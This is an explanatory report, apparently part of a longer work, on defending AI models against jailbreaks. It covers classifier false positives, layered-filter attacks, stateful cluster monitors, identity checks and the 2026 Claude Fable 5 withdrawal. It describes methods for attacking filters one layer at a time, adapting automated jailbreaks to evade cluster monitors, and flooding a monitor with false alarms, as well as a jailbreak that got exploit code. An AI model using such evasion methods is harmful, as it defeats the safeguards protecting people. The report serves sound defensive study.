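At a rate of 500 mistakes per million harmless requests, most people would never be wrongly blocked. But suppose the system receives a million harmless requests and ten real attempts to get help with a weapon. If it blocks 500 of the harmless requests and nine of the attempts, only 9 of the 509 blocked requests, or about 1.8%, are real attempts. A company that banned people after a single block would therefore mostly ban innocent users.

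The mistakes also fall mainly on people who work on related subjects. At the 17.9% rate Anthropic measured on difficult biology questions in 2025, someone who asked 20 of them would be blocked three or four times. That rate comes from testing an earlier classifier on unusually hard questions, so it probably overstates the present problem, but the overall rate of 0.05% doesn't show how often these people are blocked. Anthropic lets some organisations that it has vetted manually use its models without these filters, which helps established laboratories more than a student working alone.

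### FAR.AI's layered pipeline

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's filters to see how the layers interact, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI (*STACK*, 2025) worked with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to build an open system. It consists of Qwen3-14B, an open model, with an input classifier and an output classifier.

They first tried safety classifiers that other organisations had released. To their surprise, all of these did worse than Gemma 2, an ordinary open language model, given a short prompt with a few examples. Google had made the best of these classifiers, ShieldGemma, by fine-tuning Gemma 2. Specialised training evidently does not guarantee a better filter, at least at this size.

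The team tested the pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of requests that would be dangerous for anyone to answer, and counted only answers with the highest harm score. The results with the Gemma 2 classifiers were:

| Attack | What the attacker could learn from the target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard attacks | Only the final result | 0% |
| Attack aimed at each layer in turn | Which layer had blocked a request | 71% |
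| Attack prepared on a different pipeline | Nothing during preparation | 33% |

Like most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, the pipeline had at first resisted only attacks that nobody had designed for it.

The 71% figure comes from the best of four versions of the attack, which took 507 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors to prepare. The 33% figure also needs a small correction, because the researchers saved time by testing candidate versions on the target's separate components to pick the best one. An attacker without that access would have had to find it by trial and error against the whole system. This attack was prepared on another pipeline in only 15 hours of computing.

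The test favoured the defence in most respects. The researchers set the classifiers to block 15% of harmless requests, which no commercial service could accept. But the classifiers were small, and the researchers had no synthetic training data like Anthropic's. The output classifier also checked the answer only once it was complete. McKenzie and colleagues expect that their transferred attack would fail against a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it, so the 33% is not an estimate for Anthropic's system. However, they report finding vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working on one component at a time.

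### Hiding which layer blocked a request

Layers protect much less when an attacker can work on them separately. Suppose there are three layers, and a random attempt has a 1% chance of getting past each. If the chances are independent and the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded, getting past all three takes a million attempts on average. If the service reveals which layer stopped each attempt, the attacker can get past the first, keep what worked and move on to the next, needing only about 300 attempts in total. Real layers are not independent, and a trick that gets past one may make another harder to pass, but an attacker who can work on them separately may still need far fewer attempts.

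McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend that a refusal look the same whichever layer caused it. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the model itself could write the refusal. Response times could also reveal the layer, because a request that the first filter stops may come back sooner than one the model has answered. They therefore suggest running every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it.

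Both repairs conflict with other things a company wants. A cascade saves compute because most requests skip the compute-heavy stage. A classifier that stops an answer midway also reveals that the request passed the input check, and hiding this would make users wait for the complete answer. Harmless users also lose out, because they can rephrase a question or ask for an exemption if they know that a filter misread it.

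Transfer is harder to prevent. The researchers advise companies not to release their filters or any closely related models publicly, or use them in public moderation services. They also advise training the filters on private data so that they differ from the substitute models an attacker could obtain. As with secret weights, these measures help only until someone else releases a similar model.

Even then, the attacker learns whether the service answered, which was enough for Boundary Point Jailbreaking. But a longer search gives the company more time to notice the queries.

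## Monitoring groups of similar queries

The classifiers described so far judge one request or conversation at a time, so a failed attempt doesn't make the next one harder, and an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Davies and colleagues' one-bit attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), beat the strongest single-query classifiers. They then recommended monitoring queries in batches, because the blocked queries, viewed together, would often reveal the attack.

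A defence that judges each query alone is stateless, while a stateful defence also uses earlier queries. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the difference formally. Let xₜ be the t-th query, and let 1 mean "block" and 0 mean "allow". A stateless classifier C decides from the query alone:

C(xₜ) ∈ {0, 1}.

A stateful classifier Cₛ also uses a record S of what came before, and updates it after each query:

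Cₛ(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁) ∈ {0, 1}, with Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The record starts empty, and the defender chooses what it stores and the rule U for updating it. If someone sends the same text fifty times, a stateful classifier can allow the first copy and block the fiftieth, while a stateless classifier without randomness must treat every copy the same way.

### Stateful detectors for image classifiers

The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker may send thousands of slightly different versions of one picture to find one that the classifier gets wrong. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that looks for this pattern. It stores each user's recent queries, reducing every picture to 256 numbers. For each new picture, it finds the 50 most similar ones in that user's history and raises an alarm if their average distance from the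 new picture is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would cause an alarm.

In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the company closes an account at the first alarm, so the number of alarms measures how many accounts an attacker needs. Two standard attacks succeeded every time, but one caused about 6,400 alarms on average and the other about 290. The most effective attack they adapted to the detector succeeded 76% of the time and caused 97 alarms. An attacker with only one account could avoid alarms by waiting for the company to delete old queries. Chen and colleagues calculated that altering a single picture this way would take more than a year if the company kept queries for 100 hours.

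This defence is weaker when accounts are easier to open. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assumed that an attacker could have many accounts, so they compared each picture with those from all users. Their system turns a picture into a set of short codes, and similar pictures share many codes. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. When the service rejected every detected query, no attack succeeded, whereas attackers who persisted against the 2019 detector succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

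In 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues published an adaptive attack that, according to Sabolić and colleagues, broke both kinds of detector. Even for images, no single measure of similarity fits every known attack, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out.

### Why text is harder

Monitoring is harder for text than for images, partly because similarity is much harder to measure. Nearly all the queries in an attack on an image classifier stay close to the original picture in pixel distance, but an attacker can reword a jailbreak completely, so the defender has to compare what the queries mean.

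Similarity is also weaker evidence of an attack on a chatbot than on an image service. People rarely send an image service many nearly identical pictures for innocent reasons, but thousands of students may ask a chatbot the same question in the week before an exam, so the defender still has to decide whether a group of similar queries is harmful. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, so the record has to cover every user's messages, a vast number for a large service.

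### The cluster monitor

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed a monitor that works at this scale. They had a different threat in mind, in which an attacker splits a cyberattack into tasks that look like ordinary engineering and gives each to an AI agent under a different account. Sabolić and colleagues adapted the monitor to jailbreaks. Their version works as follows:

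1. A query classifier judges the new query alone, as in a stateless defence.
2. An embedding model turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The monitor calculates the cosine similarity between this list and the centre of every existing cluster of queries. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold, the query joins that cluster and the centre moves to the new average. Otherwise, the query opens a new cluster.
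4. When a cluster reaches a set number of different queries, a second language model reads a sample of them together and decides whether they amount to an attack.
5. If they do, the monitor blocks that cluster and every later query that joins it.

The monitor blocks a query if either the query classifier or the query's cluster calls for it. Here is a made-up example with two-dimensional embeddings, a similarity threshold of 0.6 and a review when a cluster has three members:

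| Query | Embedding | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Cluster | Query classifier alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A disguised harmful request | (1, 0) | – | – | Opens A | Block | Block |
| 2. A variation on it | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | – | Joins A | Block | Block |
| 3. A request for a soup recipe | (0, 1) | 0.32 | – | Opens B | Allow | Allow |
| 4. Another variation | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.82 | −0.28 | Joins A | Allow | Block |
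| 5. A harmless question on the same subject | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.73 | −0.60 | Joins A | Allow | Block |

After query 2, the centre of cluster A is halfway between its two members, at about (0.95, 0.32). The soup recipe's similarity to that centre is 0.32, so it starts its own cluster. Query 4 jailbreaks the query classifier, but it is the third member of A. The second model checks all three queries and classifies them as harmful, and the monitor blocks A before query 4 is answered. The monitor also blocks query 5, which comes from someone who has done nothing wrong.

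In the original monitor, the first model scores how suspicious each request is. The monitor reviews a cluster when one request in it scores high or when several are moderately suspicious. Comparing a request with cluster centres takes far less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and Brown and colleagues found almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations and compared the cluster monitor with an ordinary monitor that judged each conversation alone. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the cluster monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the cluster monitor caught 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, and both refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations.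 At that rate, either monitor would refuse about 400 harmless conversations in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, even though the attacker might have obtained a lot by then.

Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that an attack could be split among neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. They were also surprised to find that the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompt after switching accounts.

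### The November 2026 evaluation

Sabolić and colleagues, some of whom helped develop BPJ at the UK AI Security Institute, tested the monitor against automated jailbreaking. They used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, most of which they chose because they were difficult to jailbreak with BPJ. This favoured the defence, since difficult requests take longer searches, which give the monitor more queries to group. They set the similarity threshold at 0.6 and the first review at five queries. The attacker learned only whether the service had blocked each query. It could send up to 250,000 queries per harmful request with BPJ, or 9,600 with PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after each failure.

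A defence of this kind has to meet three goals. It has to group the attack's queries together, recognise the group as harmful, and avoid blocking too many harmless requests. The researchers adapted the attacks to each goal in turn. The attack success rates for the first two goals were:

| Automated attack | Query classifier alone | With the monitor | With the monitor, attack adapted to prevent grouping | With the monitor, attack adapted to mislead the second model |
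|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 77% | 0% | 97% | 100% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% | 100% | 100% |

BPJ's success rate fell from 77% to 0% because the monitor blocked its clusters within a few queries on every request, after which the attacker received only refusals and had nothing to learn from. PAIR's 9% success rate depends partly on how well the attacker had prepared. With better instructions it rose to about 26%, and with ten times as many queries to 49%. Improving the query classifier's instructions then reduced the 26% to 0%, but the version of PAIR adapted to prevent grouping still succeeded on 87% of requests.

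The adapted attacks did better against the whole defence than the originals did against the query classifier alone. The researchers think the adaptations also made the query classifier easier to fool, so the last two columns reflect more than the monitor's weakness. The monitor also did not necessarily slow the attacker down. On ten easier requests, ordinary BPJ beat the query classifier alone within about 12,000 queries, while the adapted version beat the full defence within about 3,000.

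Keeping the monitor's embedding model secret gave little protection. The version of BPJ adapted to prevent grouping still succeeded on at least 89% of requests when the attacker used a different embedding model from the defender's. Sabolić and colleagues built a second defence that compared queries in three ways, one of which used neutral summaries written by another model. It arranged the clusters in a hierarchy so that it could block related ones together. This defence stopped ordinary BPJ completely, but the adapted version succeeded on 94% of requests.

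These results may overstate how vulnerable a commercial system would be. Both defences used general-purpose models with written instructions, without the specialised training given to Anthropic's classifiers. Only one of the 35 requests concerned chemical or biological harm. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if the defence allowed the query, without checking whether a model would answer it. Still, the adapted attacks worked against every version of the monitor tested, so a company would need good evidence before assuming its own version was safe.

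### Harmless users in blocked clusters

To measure false positives, the researchers collected real prompts from public chat datasets and removed any that seemed even slightly questionable, which left 560,144. On samples of these prompts, the query classifier alone blocked 0.35%, and the full defence blocked 3.5%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, adding the monitor would raise the number wrongly blocked from 3,500 to 35,000. The true figure would probably be higher, because real traffic includes borderline requests like those the researchers removed. However, they had not tried hard to reduce the false positive rate, and a better-tuned monitor might block far fewer harmless requests.

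The similarity threshold is hard to set. A lower threshold puts more harmless queries into large clusters, which the second model may flag as attacks, while a higher one spreads an attack over many small clusters that may never grow large enough to be reviewed. Reviewing clusters later, when they are larger, saves computation but has little effect on false positives.

The third goal was also vulnerable to deliberate attack. An attacker who sent 250 queries, about 0.1% of all traffic, could raise the false positive rate by 5.2 percentage points, to nearly 9%. An attacker who always chose the busiest subject could have raised it by 9.4 points. The attacker gets no harmful answers this way, but can make the monitor so annoying that the company switches it off. A stateless classifier does not have this weakness, because one person's queries cannot change its decisions about anyone else's.

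### Account bans and identity checks

The monitor in this study had the text of the queries but no information about who sent them. A real company can also count how many queries it has blocked from each account and close the accounts with the most. This helps more when an attack needs more queries. In one set of tests on 13 requests, the adapted version of BPJ typically succeeded after 1,100 to 1,900 queries. If the service blocked half of 1,500 queries and closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need eight accounts, compared with 3,300 for the original BPJ attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Account bans are therefore most useful alongside a strong query classifier, which forces the attacker to send more queries.

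Bans also make false positives more harmful. If the monitor wrongly blocked 3.5% of someone's messages, that person would reach 100 blocks after about 2,900 messages. People who often write about a subject with a blocked cluster would reach 100 much sooner.

A company can try to link accounts by their payment details, devices and network addresses, but a determined attacker can remove these signs. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines whether queries alone are enough to link the accounts of attackers who copy a model by collecting its answers. A monitor that compared accounts detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, while monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none. But the study describes such monitoring as only a partial defence, and a customer who tests a model from ten accounts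 looks just like an attacker.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give a theoretical reason for this limit. They studied attackers who split a harmful task into individually acceptable requests, send them from accounts the service cannot connect, and combine the answers elsewhere. Their 91 test tasks needed about four requests each. If a defender cannot tell these requests from harmless ones, may block only 1% of them, and makes each decision independently, all four get through 0.99⁴, or 96%, of the time, and an attacker who can retry will almost always succeed.

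If harmless users return to the same accounts while attackers keep opening new ones, the defender can treat new accounts with more suspicion. But Sun and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks. None of the ten defences they tested stopped the attacks within the limits on false positives. These results apply only indirectly to jailbreaks, which are easier to detect in principle because the underlying request is itself forbidden. Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need more than the queries, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for each new identity.

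Identity checks can provide both. Anthropic introduced them in April 2026 for a "small number of cases", as Biometric Update reported in *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may have to show a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. If each false or borrowed identity cost an attacker $20, the identities for an attack that needs 3,300 accounts would cost $66,000, but those for an attack that needs eight would cost $160.

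The checks also burden everyone else. A person without an accepted document may lose access, and a leaked passport scan is much harder to replace than a password. Anthropic leaves the images with its contractor, Persona, which limits who can see them but concentrates many people's documents at one company. Anthropic says it will not use the images for training. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that privacy advocates object to AI platforms collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of access.

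### Keeping the queries

A service can compare only the queries it has kept, so a longer history slows attackers down. By the same reasoning that gave a one-year wait for a 100-hour history, a 30-day history would have made the patient attacker wait about eight years. Keeping queries also puts users' privacy at risk. The 2019 image detector reduced that risk because it needed only 256 numbers per picture, but the cluster monitor's second model has to read the queries or summaries of them.

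Many businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as Best-of-N jailbreaking, are visible only across many requests. The evaluation by Sabolić and colleagues supports this, since the cluster monitor reduced the success rate of a similar attack from 60% to 11%. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of reviewers can read a conversation if an automated system flags it.

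Customers in regulated industries, such as banking and healthcare, found these terms hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced a system that can keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage, where software automatically searches them for signs of misuse. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the history it had described as necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

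OpenAI had previewed a similar system in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually. In the new system, software looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem, which the company can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic's system instead warns the customer, whose staff investigate. That works well if a criminal has stolen an employee's password, but less well if the customer is the attacker. Neither announcement explains whether the software can compare different customers' records, which it would need to do to catch an attacker who spreads one search across several organisations.

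## Claude Fable 5: the model withdrawn over a reported jailbreak

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions and ended zero data retention for its most capable models. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of approved organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 had the same weights but was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers to stop people from using it for cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Three days later, after hearing of a jailbreak, the US government restricted access to both versions, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

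### A fallback instead of a refusal

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the service notifies the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. For cybersecurity, they work in two stages, a probe followed by a separate classifier, like the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

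Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) indicates how much capability an attacker loses when the fallback sends a request to Opus 4.8. In a test of writing attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts without safeguards and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The attacker still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, which can be considerable. An automated attacker got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57% of a set of mostly simple offensive tasks, compared with 5% for Fable 5.

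Like OpenAI's option to retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model, a fallback makes false positives less disruptive, so the company can set its classifiers more strictly. But an attacker can learn from the notice that the classifier flagged the request, which is all the information Boundary Point Jailbreaking needs.

### Tests before and after the release

Anthropic's launch announcement said that over 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, most of this testing was on a different model. Contestants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, including the same classifier but a different probe. CyberScoop later reported that the 1,000 hours were spent testing Fable 5 itself, an easy mistake to make from the announcement.

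| Tester | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task, in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | No harmful answers to single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | A jailbreak for attacking Firefox, which took five days to adapt from an earlier version, and others for simpler tasks |
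| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single harmful questions within hours, and for some steps of longer attacks about two days later |

Fable 5 resisted all 30 public jailbreaks, but the institute's experts needed only hours to make a new one. They could not reliably get the model to complete long attacks, and they warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took. The bounty contestants had fewer options because they could not automate their attacks through the API or go back a step after a block. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking and found no universal jailbreak, though it got some answers to single questions.

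Shortly after the release, someone who publishes jailbreaks under the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only bypassed the model's own refusals, while the separate classifiers kept working. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

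The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Getting a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse is a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the answer isn't dangerous. Anthropic's distinction is still useful, because the classifiers are its main protection against the worst requests. But only Anthropic could check the screenshots against its records.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

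Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers sent Anthropic a report on a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) uses sources on several sides to reconstruct what happened next. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials, but not what those companies had found.

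On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Simon Willison ran a script that queried Fable 5 every minute, and reports in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Washington time.

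The order is well documented, although the government had not published its text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. A legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were not designed for AI models used over the internet.

The two sides disagree about why the government issued an order at all. Most of the officials who explained the decision did so anonymously, but David Sacks, a White House adviser, did so in a public post reported by Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* includes an official's complaint about Anthropic's attitude.

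| Point in dispute | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to act first | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios. Sacks said that its chief executive refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw. | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, with no details of the threat. |
| Seriousness of the jailbreak | A trusted partner had found it, and Mythos was more dangerous than other companies' models. | It was narrow, and other public models could do the same work. |
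| Response | Anthropic did not take the problem seriously enough and was hard to reach, an official told Fox Business. | Its executives were in touch within 15 minutes. |

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, relying on the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The order's scope fits these accounts because it covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new.

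Anthropic and the government were also in a legal dispute over military use of the company's models. CyberScoop quotes Senator Mark Warner asking whether objective security concerns were really behind the order. Sacks denied any connection with the military dispute. Public evidence doesn't settle the question, and the government could have had several motives.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has advised the government on export controls. In the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in the code but would repair it, which required finding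 the flaws first. The researchers then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and argued that nobody could block it without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order, but they had not read the report, so their signatures are little evidence about the jailbreak itself.

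Anthropic's statement of 12 June, which Willison quotes, mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

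These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that they could not have got elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what someone else might have got with the same technique. Using known and planted flaws lets testers check the answers, but such flaws may be easy to find. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which finds flaws that other models miss. If the classifiers let Fable 5 repair code freely, it might have revealed a harder flaw in code that nobody had examined. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it does not describe a test on code with flaws that only Mythos could find. Such a test would have addressed the government's concern much more directly.

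The UK institute's jailbreak seems more worrying than Amazon's. It worked on questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and partly on longer attacks. Anthropic had published it on the day of release, and this prompted no order. On 30 June Anthropic described all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 until then as minor, which is hard to reconcile with what the institute found.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an outside assessment by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), took neither side. It called the jailbreak's severity contested and treated the lack of an established way to assess severity as the real failure.

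### The safety margin

Anthropic argued in part that Amazon's technique had reached only a "safety margin". Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who slightly fools them gets an answer to one of those rather than to a dangerous request. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks, and an attacker can disguise any request so that its score drops by 0.2. The table compares a small margin, where the classifier blocks requests scoring 0.7 or higher, with a large margin, where it blocks those scoring 0.5 or higher.

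| Request | Score | Score with disguise | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug a login page | 0.55 | – | Allowed | Blocked |
| Find a simple flaw | 0.60 | 0.40 | Allowed | Blocked, but allowed with the disguise |
| Build a working attack | 0.85 | 0.65 | Blocked, but allowed with the disguise | Blocked either way |

With the large margin, the disguise still lowers the classifier's scores, but the attacker only gets help finding a simple flaw. The margin also flags the harmless request from the person debugging a login page. A better disguise that lowered scores by 0.4 would get the working attack past even the large margin, so the margin helps only against small reductions in score. It also works only if more dangerous requests generally score higher. A dangerous request that happens to score 0.55 is already near the threshold.

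Anthropic distinguishes three levels of jailbreak severity. A minor jailbreak stays within the margin, or sometimes allows requests that could be for either attack or defence. A narrow harmful jailbreak yields one kind of dangerous help. The most serious level is a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's list of what the classifiers should block, published in early July, puts developing exploits among the "high-risk dual use" activities, which are part of normal security work but have a high potential for harm. Finding flaws that other models can already find is in a lower-risk group, much of which Fable 5 blocks only as a precaution. The exploit that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers is hard to count as part of that precautionary margin. Other models could easily write the exploit, so the practical harm was probably small, but the classifiers had still let through something from a group they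 were supposed to block.

The margin inconveniences many users who have done nothing suspicious. If 5% of sessions involve a fallback, that is 50,000 in every million. Not all of these are mistakes, because Anthropic deliberately sends most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris describes a question about bee flatulence that triggered the biology filter. As with Anthropic's earlier classifiers, the people affected are mainly those who work on related subjects.

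### The repair and its side effects

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

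A 99% block rate is less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying, though the repeated blocks would give Anthropic a good reason to look at the account. The figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic's announcement gave no block rate for variations on it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both versions, including the one that had prompted the order, were "extraordinarily strong". However, this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it came as part of a negotiated settlement.

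Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The figure of under 5% of sessions predates the repair, so it may now be too low. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The block rate suggests she was wrong about the first claim, at least for this one technique, but the extra false positives support the second. Her larger complaint was that organisations without access to Mythos 5 now get a weaker model for the work that protects them, while attackers can use open-weight models that have no such classifiers.

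Some of this may have been unavoidable, because a program's owner and someone planning to attack it can make the same request to repair it, and a classifier that sees only the text has little basis for telling them apart. Anthropic says it will keep blocking high-risk security work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Identity checks could therefore be an alternative to a wide margin, though they would have the same drawbacks as elsewhere.

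### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic also proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

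| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other tools can do the same | It does expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
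| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work | It is already public |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other axes. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which an assessor may raise if the total understates the danger. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disabled safeguards across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4, while help with a well-known attack from common tutorials would be CJS-0.

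Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's rating can change over time. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in Log4j, software that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner can find the flaw too.

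The example also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a level. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total even though that one flaw put systems around the world at risk. The draft therefore lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a possible reason to exceed the calculated level.

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, because weaker models did the same work. That would make it CJS-0, even though the technique seems to have been easy to use and discover. An assessor who found even a small capability gain would have to count those axes too. The rating therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor finds any gain, and on which rival models they choose for comparison.

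Measuring a jailbreak against what is already available makes sense for a single decision, since blocking help that an attacker can get elsewhere achieves little. It works less well if every company does it. If three companies' models can all be jailbroken to give the same dangerous help, each company can cite the other two and rate its own jailbreak as CJS-0, and none has a reason to fix it.

### Who should score a jailbreak

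Anthropic could not be a neutral judge of a jailbreak that had taken its best models off the market while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon also had an interest, as a major investor in Anthropic, and so did the government, which was fighting the company in court. Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as a reviewer, but her criticism of the repair suggests that she was not simply taking its side.

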